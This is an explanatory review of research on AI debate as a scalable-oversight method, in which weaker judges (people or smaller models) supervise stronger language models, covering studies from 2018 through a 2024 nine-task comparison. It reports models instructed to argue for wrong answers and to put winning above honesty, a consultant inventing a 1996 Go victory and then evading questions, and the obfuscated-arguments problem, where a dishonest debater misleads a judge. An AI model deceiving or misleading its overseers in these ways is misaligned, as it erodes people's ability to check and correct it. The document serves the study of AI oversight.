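# Weak Language Model Judges Overseeing Stronger Models Across Many Task Types

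## 2018 to early 2024: the idea of debate and its tests on one reading task

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that asks how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task being supervised. In its experiments, a weaker judge usually has to decide which answer to a question is right. A stronger language model (a program such as GPT-4 or Claude, which has learned from huge amounts of text to write and reason in words) helps the judge, but may not be honest. In the best-known version, debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Up to early 2024, most tests of debate in ordinary language used a single set of reading questions, and the results ranged from no benefit to a large one.

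### Why a weaker judge might supervise a stronger model

Developers shape current language models largely through human feedback. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that would score well. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people can't, training will reward answers for sounding true.

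The difficulty grows as models become more capable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call it a dependency trap in *Confirmation bias*. People most want help from AI where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet they need human judgment to know whether the AI is reliable there. The usual proposed solution pairs a powerful model that nobody fully trusts with a weaker judge that people do trust, either a person or a smaller model. Researchers then look for a procedure that lets the judge check the powerful model's work.

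Such a procedure is hard to test on questions that no human can answer, because nobody can check the results. Researchers instead use questions that experts can answer and the judge can't. They call this design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version in which people chatted with an unreliable model before answering hard questions. The participants did better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. Careful judging may not explain much of that gain. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. Participants could beat both the model's score and their own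 unaided score by answering what they knew and copying the model on everything else, without ever noticing a model error.

Many experiments replace the human judge with a weaker language model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cite cost and speed as reasons. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used both kinds of judge, and the human verdicts took annotators over a thousand hours. The researchers also could not reuse a story once a person had seen it, because people remember what they read. Models keep no memory between trials, so they could judge the same 400 questions in one experiment after another. But the model judges in that study favored longer arguments, sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and were overconfident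 throughout, whereas the human judges in debates tended to be underconfident.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the idea with a choice of vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, because the agents focus on the one line of argument that decides the choice.

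The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent trained to win will do best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that can run only fast checks, meaning ones whose running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer only questions that have fast algorithms (the class P). If an agent can give H a proposed solution x, H can answer any question whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP). With two opposed agents, Alice wins if she has some statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). Each extra round widens the range of questions H can answer. With polynomially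 many rounds and perfect play, H can answer everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, a weak judge can settle a dispute between two stronger debaters, Alice and Bob, over how many prime numbers lie below some enormous limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together give the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and gives new counts. The disputed range halves at every step until it contains a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

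Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, and said that experiments would have to settle whether the central claim holds for real judges and real questions. In their own small experiment, a classifier had to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels, which two competing agents chose. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The classifier, acting as judge, had limited information and the agents could not fake a pixel, and both features recur in the later work. Irving and colleagues noted that when the material is too large to show the judge, debate works only if the agents can't lie about the parts they reveal.

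In 2020, Barnes and Christiano raised an objection to the central claim that they called the obfuscated arguments problem (recounted in Arnesen and colleagues, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). A dishonest debater can build a chain of argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short, simple rebuttal, and the judge cannot tell who is right.

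### One question under three protocols

A protocol is the fixed procedure by which the judge gets help before giving a verdict. The main protocols are easier to tell apart with an example from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The question asks for the main concern of an automated alien ship carrying human passengers in a science-fiction story. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect one is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The paper includes arguments that hired writers composed for both answers.

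In direct question answering, the judge answers with no help from a stronger model. On a reading task, the judge may see only the question and the two answers, in which case it can do little more than guess. If it can also read the whole article, it should usually answer correctly. The judge's accuracy without and with the article gives a floor and a ceiling for any procedure in between.

In consultancy, one stronger model that has read the story argues for a single answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. In the assigned form, the researchers choose the answer, which is wrong half the time. Suppose the consultant has to defend the answer about bounty hunters. It can quote the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, then add that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. If the judge asks where the story mentions bounty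 hunters, the consultant can reply with another suggestive quotation. The judge would have trouble telling whether the consultant has no better evidence or is withholding it.

Debate adds a second copy of the model, which has read the same story and defends the other answer. It can point out that no bounty hunters appear in the story and quote the passage in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The first copy can reply, perhaps by quoting a character who compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare. After a set number of rounds, the judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer. The judge still hasn't seen the story, but has heard from a debater with a reason to look for flaws in the bounty-hunter theory.

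The debaters in this example can see material that the judge can't, which is called *information asymmetry*. With a *capability gap*, by contrast, everyone sees the same material but the judge knows less or reasons less well, as when a small model judges a debate between two larger models about a physics problem. In both cases, the usual measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known correct answer.

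### Why assigned consultancy is a low bar

Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy as a baseline for debate, to simulate a worst case of RLHF in which one unreliable expert talks to a person who can't check it. The consultant is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. This keeps the comparison with debate fair, because each answer in a debate also starts with a 50% chance of being correct, but it makes the baseline easy to beat.

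Let h be the share of cases in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is correct, and d the share in which the judge accepts it when it is wrong. The two situations are equally common, so

accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − d) = ½ + ½(h − d).

A judge who always believes the consultant (h = d = 1) or never believes it (h = d = 0) scores exactly 50%, the same as a coin flip, because accuracy depends only on the difference between h and d. A judge who sides with the consultant 90% of the time can score at most 60%, and only if every answer it rejects is wrong (h = 1, d = 0.8).

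Outside the experiment, a model speaks for itself, and if it gives the right answer nine times in ten, a judge who always believes it scores 90%. Assigned consultancy makes the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the same judge scores only 50%. Another protocol can therefore beat it just by keeping a credulous judge from accepting whatever the consultant argues. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, urged researchers to let the consultant pick its own side. The other natural baseline is direct question answering, in which the judge answers without help. It is hard to beat when the judge has a fair chance of answering correctly alone, but a judge who can't see the story scores close to 50%.

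### First tests on QuALITY

The stories came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether models could understand long documents. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and people who had read the whole passage wrote the questions. Annotators under tight time pressure could answer only half of them, so skimming isn't enough. For debate, researchers cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. The later studies mainly used old science-fiction stories, where general knowledge doesn't help, so withholding the story makes almost anyone a non-expert.

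The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid experienced writers to produce a short argument for each answer, supported by one to three excerpts from the passage. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question. Workers could always open the passage, and in some rounds they also saw the excerpts, while in others they saw both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further, and workers did best with the excerpts alone. A quarter of them said they mistrusted the arguments.

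The writers in that study had worked independently and had not rebutted each other. To test whether rebuttals would help, Parrish and colleagues commissioned counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the passage and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. Under a second set of instructions, which paid judges to abstain when unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

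In both experiments, judges could look at the passage, if only briefly, so they had another source of information. Michael and colleagues gave their judges no direct access to the story. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters, consultants and judges. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the judge saw highlighted and knew to be genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges competed on a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who immediately puts 50% on each answer scores −1.

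Judges reached 84% accuracy in human debates and 74% in human consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). The average judge score was −0.89 in the debates and −1.24 in the consultancies, where judges would have scored better on average by giving up at the start. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael's team attributed the contrast with earlier null results to longer debates, a judge who couldn't read the story at all, and the judge's freedom to ask questions.

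With GPT-4 as debater or consultant, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. A good part of the reason is that GPT-4 was much worse than people at defending wrong answers. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, whereas judges were right in 87% of the cases where GPT-4 defended a wrong answer and 74% where it defended the correct one. GPT-4 also quoted the story less than half as much as people did, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated something already on the page, compared with 3% for human debaters. An opponent adds little when the consultant rarely misleads the judge, so the GPT-4 result reflects the limits of GPT-4 in 2023 more than the value of debate. The human result is also limited, because the team added the consultancy condition only in June 2023, months after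 the debates had begun, and the mix of participants changed along the way. They ran partial checks for this, but a ten-point gap from 250 sessions, with a p-value so close to the significance threshold, is more suggestive than conclusive.

In the same year, Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported a test in which versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 served as both debaters and judge, and the judge could not see the passage. Earlier attempts at the company had failed because models did not engage with their opponents, so here each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. On 500 held-out questions, the judge was right 73.1% of the time before further training and 77.7% after the team trained the debaters to win and the judge to pick correctly. A "blind" judge with no arguments was right about 67% of the time, both before and after training.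 Guessing would give 50%, so something in the questions or answer options was revealing the answer. Measured against the blind judge, the arguments added about 6 points before training and 11 after. Radhakrishnan also found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and called testing more tasks, including ones with a real gap in capability, the obvious next step.

### Khan and colleagues, February 2024

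In February 2024, Khan and colleagues published the study that made the strongest case for debate. They used the stories again but prepared the debaters more carefully. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of hurried readers had. GPT-4-Turbo, then among the most capable models, played both debaters and the consultant. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each of three rounds. Each debater had 150 words per round and the consultant had 300, so the judge read the same amount in either protocol. A simple program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the instructions told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

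Khan and colleagues raised the quality of the arguments by best-of-N sampling with N = 16, without training the models on the judge's verdicts. The model wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. They used this method for both debaters and consultants, whether the answer being defended was right or wrong.

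In the main test, 21 human judges who had passed a qualifying phase gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Language models judged the same protocols. To offset the models' bias toward one position, Khan and colleagues ran each judgment twice, reversing the debaters' order the second time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Language model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Assigned consultancy | 78% | 54% |
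| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| The whole story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and this held for each model judge on a larger set of 400 questions. With debate, human judges were nearly as accurate as a reader of the story. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is a looser comparison than the others. For the model judges, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, which is surprising given how heavily Michael's team had emphasized interaction.

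The 54% accuracy in the consultancy row means, by the formula above, that the model judges accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, identified the cause: the model judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, which made it far too easy to exploit. Much of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with model judges therefore reflects how badly that judge did when only one side spoke. Human judges were less credulous and scored 78% with a consultant. Debate's lead with them was 10 points, the same as Michael's team had found with human debaters.

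In consultancies, the most common reason for human judges' errors, present in 74% of them, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates, the most common reason, present in 67% of errors, was that the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly. As models improve, errors from badly chosen quotations should become rarer, and errors from failing to get evidence out of a consultant should become more common.

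Khan and colleagues found some direct evidence for that prediction. They built twenty debaters from four language models, using different amounts of sampling and revision, and ranked them by how often each persuaded a judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive models gained more when they defended the correct answer than when they defended the wrong one. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy. The debate result matters because the original proposal uses debate to train models, with the judge's approval as the reward. If training models to win also makes verdicts more accurate, developers could train on approval without an answer key. But the evidence was correlational and came from models that had already been through RLHF, which tends to make them better at defending true answers than false ones.

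By early 2024, debate had clearly succeeded with language models as both debaters and judges, but only on one task. The judges' ignorance in that task was artificial, because the researchers had withheld the story from them. Debaters could prove their claims by quoting the story, while a judge without help had to guess. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their stronger models were stronger only in what they could see, and debate had shown little benefit in their brief trials with nothing hidden. A future supervisor is unlikely to be missing just one document, and may instead have the whole proof, program or scientific argument in view but be unable to follow it. It was still unknown whether debate would help on mathematics, code, science or images, or help a judge who could see everything the debaters saw.

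## July 2024: how the nine-task comparison was built

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger comparison, which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They designed it to test gaps in reasoning and knowledge as well as hidden documents.

The comparison covers nine tasks with 128 questions each, for a total of 1,152. The researchers varied the task, the protocol and the judge. The whole study took about five million model calls, each a request to a model for one piece of text.

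### Nine tasks with two answers each

Most of the source datasets are multiple-choice tests with more than two options. Kenton and colleagues generally kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so a random guess is right 50% of the time. A random wrong answer may be easier to rule out than the most tempting one, which Khan and colleagues had used in their questions about stories.

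The tasks fall into three groups. *Extractive* tasks come with an article that the debaters can read but the judge can't. *Closed* tasks have no source text, so everyone sees the same question and answers. The single *multimodal* task includes images, which everyone can see.

| Task | Subject | The two answers | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | Correct answer, tempting wrong answer | The story |
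| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | True, false | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | Correct answer, random wrong answer | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| MMLU | High school and college subjects | Correct answer, random wrong answer | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat falsehoods | Correct answer, random wrong answer | Nothing |
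| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic problems | Correct reasoning, altered reasoning | Nothing |
| GPQA | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | Correct answer, random wrong answer | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics | Two Python programs | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Correct answer, random wrong answer | Nothing |

For QuALITY, the team reused 400 questions from Khan and colleagues, which made the two studies comparable. They also listed its drawbacks. Extra rounds had not helped in the earlier study, which suggests that the opening speeches settle most questions. Verified quotations alone had also helped the judge more than quotations combined with arguments, but human supervisors of a very capable AI may not have a tool to verify its evidence.

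BoolQ needed no conversion because its questions already have two answers. Its articles are short, which makes experiments faster, and Kenton and colleagues recommend it as a check before trying other tasks. But language models probably know many of the answers already, so a judge is at less of a disadvantage when it can't read the article.

GPQA appears twice, in an extractive and a closed version. In the extractive version, the debaters receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer and must quote from it, so the debater with the wrong answer has to find support in a text that explains why the other answer is right. In the closed version, the debaters have no explanation, so they rely on what they know and may not know which side is right. Comparing the two versions shows how much the explanation matters, although removing it changes both what the debaters know and what the judge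 lacks.

Each PrOntoQA problem has a set of statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and a conclusion to test, such as "Fae is not herbivorous". The researchers made the wrong option by copying the dataset's correct chain of reasoning and swapping "is" and "is not". A judge that follows each step carefully needs no outside knowledge to choose between the two options.

The study's summary lists coding among the skills it covers, but the coding task, GSM8KQA, involves no debugging or software development. The judge reads two short Python programs that each compute a numerical answer to a school mathematics problem. The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren. In an example that Kenton and colleagues give, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the question is how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The researchers had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 programs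 per problem, ran them all, and kept one whose output matched the dataset's answer and one whose output didn't. Neither the judge nor the debaters could run the programs.

The multimodal task uses 2,035 MMMU questions that come with a written explanation, so a later version could hide the explanation from the judge. One example shows two images and asks whether either or both of the things pictured harm potatoes.

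### The models

Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and the consultant in the main experiments. The four judges were Gemma 7B, a small Google model with public weights; OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which Khan and colleagues had also used as a judge; Gemini Pro 1.0; and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could handle images, so it was the only judge on MMMU.

With four judges on eight text tasks and one judge on MMMU, there are 33 pairings of task and judge. They differ in the kind of advantage the debaters have:

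- In 15 pairings, a weaker model judges a closed task. The debaters have only a capability gap in their favor.
- In 9, a weaker model judges an extractive task, so the debaters are both more capable and better informed.
- In 3, Gemini Pro 1.5 judges an extractive task, and the debaters' only advantage is the hidden text.
- In 6, Gemini Pro 1.5 judges a closed task or MMMU. The judge and the debaters are the same model and see the same material.

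The last group can show whether a model improves by listening to copies of itself, but it provides little evidence about supervising a stronger model. All of the image-task pairings are in that group. Most of the new evidence on capability gaps therefore comes from the 15 closed-task pairings, and five of those use Gemma 7B as the judge, which may be too weak to follow the arguments.

### A default debate, step by step

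One BoolQ question is whether the cystic duct, which carries bile from the gall bladder, is the same as the common bile duct. The answers are "true" and "false", and "false" is correct. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, named Alice and Bob, debate the question. Alice always defends the first answer and Bob the second, so Alice has to argue that the two ducts are the same.

Each debater receives the question, both answers, its assigned side and the article. Its instructions are to persuade the judge in a "scholarly yet assertive tone" and to keep each speech to 150 words. Before each speech it writes out its thinking, which neither the judge nor the opponent sees. Its first-round instructions are to consider what background the judge needs, plan an argument and choose passages from the article.

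The debaters speak simultaneously, as in the earlier study. In the example, both rely on the fact that the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct join to form the common bile duct. Alice argues that the cystic duct is therefore part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. Bob argues that two ducts that join to form a third must be separate from it.

As in Khan and colleagues' study, a program then searches the article for the exact text of each quoted passage and marks the passage as verified or unverified. Alice had shortened the sentence with an ellipsis, so the program marked her passage unverified even though the words came from the article. The program checks only the wording. If Alice had copied the sentence in full, the program would have marked it verified, but her conclusion would still have been wrong.

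The prompts use the word "passage" because models asked for "quotes" tended to pick out lines of dialogue, or found nothing to quote in articles without characters. On closed tasks, the instructions omit the passages and the checker, and the debaters only make claims.

For each speech in the transcript, the debater writes four versions and Gemini Pro 1.5 chooses the most persuasive, a method called best-of-N sampling (here N = 4). Khan and colleagues had ranked versions by comparing each one with a dummy argument and using the probabilities that the selecting model assigned to its choice. Kenton and colleagues did not have access to those probabilities for their debater model, and thought it more principled to compare the versions with one another.

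Gemini Pro 1.5 selects the speeches even when a different model will judge the debate. It chooses the ones it finds most persuasive, which may not be the ones that would most persuade GPT-3.5 or Gemma 7B. Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate when another model, GPT-4-Base, selected the speeches.

In the second round, each debater lists the biggest flaws in its opponent's argument and writes a critique. In the third, it lists the criticisms it has received and answers them. Khan and colleagues had also used three rounds, because that was the fewest that let each side both attack and defend. The judge then reads the question, the answers and up to 900 words of debate, and replies with the number of its chosen answer, without giving any reasoning. It sees no examples of earlier debates.

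One debate therefore requires:

- 24 draft speeches (2 debaters × 3 rounds × 4 drafts)
- 6 selections (2 debaters × 3 rounds)
- 1 verdict

Each debate takes 31 calls, compared with 7 if each debater wrote only one draft. One debate on each of the 1,152 questions takes 35,712 calls, less than 1% of the five million total. The rest come from the other protocols, the different judges and debaters, and many variations of the setup.

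In most experiments, Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice with the answers in opposite order, to offset the judges' bias toward one position. They generated a new debate for the second run, whereas Khan and colleagues had kept the same debate and changed only the order of presentation. Kenton and colleagues left out debates in which the judge asks questions, because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from them.

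### Consultancy and the unaided judge

Consultancy also lasts three rounds, but the judge takes part. It asks the consultant a question after each of the first two speeches and gives its verdict after the third, for a total of 6 model calls. The researchers ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with it defending the wrong one, so each question took 12 calls. Judge accuracy is the average over both runs.

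In one example from TruthfulQA, the question is when an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the dataset's correct answer is 2016. The consultant, assigned an earlier date, claims that a program did it in 1996. The judge asks for a source and the names of the program and the player. The consultant names Handtalk, a program from the 1990s, but no player. When the judge asks again, the consultant replies that records from that time are hard to find. The judge decides that the consultant is avoiding the question and picks 2016. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both roles, so the example shows how the protocol should work with a judge as capable as the consultant.

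The comparison with debate is less even than in the earlier study, for reasons that have nothing to do with the opponent:

- Kenton and colleagues gave consultants and debaters 150 words each, without the longer limit that Khan and colleagues had allowed consultants, so a judge reads up to 900 words of argument in a debate and 450 in a consultancy.
- Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive speeches in both protocols. Kenton and colleagues describe doing so only for debate.
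- The consultant's instructions include the advice that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty." The debaters' instructions have no such line.

The effect of these differences is unclear. Using a single draft changed accuracy little in debates, but the researchers did not test the effect of the word limits or the line about honesty. Debate's lead over consultancy in this study may therefore partly reflect differences other than the presence of an opponent.

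Direct question answering takes one call. On the extractive tasks, the researchers ran it both with and without the article. They needed no new transcripts for the open versions of debate and consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would choose. Instead, they selected the matching cases from the debates and consultancies they had already run.

### Confidence intervals and significance tests

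With 128 questions per task, luck in the choice of questions can shift the results by several points. Kenton and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval around each accuracy figure. Where they had run a question twice with the answers swapped, they first averaged the two results, because two verdicts on the same question are not independent. They then treated the questions as independent draws from a normal distribution, which gives the standard formula

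interval = mean ± 1.96 × s/√n,

where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the scores.

For a judge who is right 80% of the time, with one verdict per question, the interval on a single task is about ±7 percentage points. Pooling the tasks in a group narrows it to about ±4 points for the three extractive tasks and ±3 for the five closed ones. Averaging two verdicts per question narrows the intervals further. Differences of a few points on a single task are therefore weak evidence, and most of the evidence comes from the pooled figures.

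Kenton and colleagues used a *paired permutation test* to compare two protocols. The same judge answered the same questions under both, so if the protocols were equally good, it wouldn't matter which result on a given question came from which protocol. The test swaps the two results on a random selection of questions, recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The team called a difference significant if the p-value was below 0.05.

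As an invented example, suppose that the results of debate and direct question answering differ on 20 of 128 questions, and that debate is right on 14 of the 20. Debate is ahead by 8 questions, or about 6 percentage points. The other 108 questions have no effect on the test, because swapping two identical results changes nothing. The p-value is the chance that 20 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6, which is about 0.12, so the lead would not be significant. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because a question that is hard under both protocols no longer adds noise.

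Kenton and colleagues ran these tests for every pair of protocols, separately for each judge and each group of tasks, which gives 39 comparisons among the four main protocols. If no protocol were better than any other, about two of the 39 p-values would still fall below 0.05 by chance. The researchers describe no correction for this, so a single p-value just under the threshold is weak evidence of a difference. The intervals and tests also do not account for uncertainty from the setup, such as the wording of the prompts.

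### What the design can and cannot measure

The study can measure whether a given judge, as released, answers more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy or on its own. It cannot show directly whether debate would work for training models, which is the main reason for studying it. In theory, accurate supervision is guaranteed only once the debaters have trained on the judge's verdicts for long enough that neither can do better by changing its strategy. In this study, the models argued as a prompt told them to, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts only weakly imitates training pressure.

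As in the earlier study, RLHF may also have left the debaters worse at defending wrong answers, making the judges' job easier than it would be with a model that lies well. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

The judges' training may instead have made debate look worse than it would with judges trained to judge debates. Developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly, because benchmarks test this and users usually want it, so a judge may be less practiced at weighing two opposed arguments than at answering alone. The nine tasks also use public datasets, so the judges may have seen some of the questions and answers in training. A judge that already remembers an answer has little to gain from a debate, which would make the protocols look more alike than they are.

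The models standing in for powerful AI were also far from superhuman, and no people judged the debates, so the study doesn't show whether a person could follow the arguments of a much more capable system. Kenton and colleagues did not release their code, but they published their full prompts and sample transcripts, so other researchers can rebuild most of the experiment.

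## July 2024: what weak judges gained on each type of task

In the 2024 comparison, debate clearly helped most judges when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. When everyone saw the same text, debate helped one judge a little, made two less accurate, and made no significant difference for the fourth. Debate beat assigned consultancy in nearly every comparison, but it beat a judge answering alone much less often.

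Kenton and colleagues show judge accuracy in charts rather than tables. In the text, they say which protocol did better and give exact p-values for three comparisons. The table below compares debate with direct question answering by a judge without access to the article. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters throughout.

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks | Image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate | Not run |
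| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not run |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not run |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

### Extractive tasks

All four judges, even Gemma 7B, the weakest, did best when they read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues concluded that a judge uses information better when it reads it directly than when it gets it through a debate or a consultant. Khan and colleagues had found the same on science-fiction stories.

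Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of their team's work, that in theory a judge who sees a debate should do nearly as well as one who has the full article, or even better, but that debate did significantly worse in these experiments. The result doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes fully trained debaters, but it shows a large gap between the theory and what the models of 2024 could do.

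GPT-3.5, Pro 1.0 and Pro 1.5 were all more accurate after a debate than under the weaker baselines, which were judging after a consultancy and answering on their own. Khan and colleagues had shown this only for stories, and mostly with OpenAI's models as debaters. The new study extends the result to a group of tasks that includes Wikipedia articles and expert explanations of science questions, with a Google model as debater. The stories could still account for much of the group result, but Kenton and colleagues report that BoolQ, the Wikipedia task, showed many of the same patterns as QuALITY, the story task. They also plotted every task separately, but a single task is too small for modest differences from its group to mean much.

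Pro 1.5 gives the clearest evidence about the effect of hidden text, because the judge and the debaters were the same model and the only difference was that the debaters had the article. As a judge, it gained from debate on the extractive tasks but did worse with it on the closed ones, so a judge doesn't have to be weaker than the debaters to benefit from debate if they can read something it can't.

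Gemma 7B was the exception. It was no more accurate with debate than alone, and one sentence in the paper implies that it was less accurate. Even verified quotations from the hidden article didn't help it. Stronger judges were generally more accurate under every protocol, with GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 roughly level and Pro 1.5 ahead of both. Khan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they gave the same debates to different judges. The more capable judges were better at recognizing the correct argument, however strong the debaters were.

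### Closed tasks

Debate also beat consultancy on the closed tasks for all four judges. No earlier study had shown this on questions without a source text. The result is less impressive than it seems, because assigned consultancy can lower the accuracy of a judge that would often be right alone.

Suppose that a judge answers 75% of the questions correctly on its own, and that it accepts whatever the consultant argues on 40% of them, chosen without regard to difficulty. On those questions it will be right half the time, so its overall accuracy falls to 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%. If debate merely leaves the same judge at 75%, it beats consultancy by ten points without having taught the judge anything. (The numbers are invented.)

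Direct question answering is the more demanding comparison, and the results differed among the four judges. Gemma 7B was less accurate with a debate than alone, while GPT-3.5 was more accurate with one (p = 0.037). The difference for Pro 1.0 was not significant (p = 0.1). Pro 1.5 was less accurate after judging a debate between two copies of itself, one of which always had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues had found something similar in brief trials where no information was hidden from the judge and the judge was also the same model as the debaters.

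The p-values give a rough idea of how small the effects were. The five closed tasks have 640 questions in total. If a judge's verdict with debate differed from its verdict alone on a fifth of them, or 128 questions, a lead of about 24 questions (slightly less than 4 percentage points) would produce a p-value close to GPT-3.5's, and a gap of about 20 questions (3 points) would produce Pro 1.0's p-value of 0.1. The real gaps depend on how often the verdicts differed, and averaging two runs per question complicates the arithmetic, but the two effects may be almost the same size even though only GPT-3.5's p-value is below 0.05.

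GPT-3.5's result also loses statistical significance under a common correction for running several tests, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is 0.0125 for the four judges on closed tasks, or 0.025 if only two of them are counted, and GPT-3.5's p-value is 0.037.

### Are GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the right judges to look at?

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 judges together that debate gave either a small benefit or none on closed tasks. They leave out Gemma 7B because they think it is probably too weak to learn much from the protocols. They leave out Pro 1.5 because results from a model judging its equals are weak evidence about overseeing a stronger one.

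The argument for leaving out Pro 1.5 is sound because it follows from the design and would apply whatever the result had been. Still, Pro 1.5's loss shows that debate can make a competent judge worse. A developer who used debate on every question, including those the judge could already answer, might lose accuracy.

The argument for leaving out Gemma 7B is harder to assess. Kenton and colleagues don't define "too weak" separately from the results, so their argument risks being circular, because excluding a judge for not benefiting from debate makes debate look better on the judges that remain. Some evidence does support the exclusion. Gemma 7B had the weakest reported abilities of the four judges, and it was the only one that didn't benefit from debate on the extractive tasks. A judge that can't make use of verified quotations probably can't follow an argument about graduate-level chemistry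 either.

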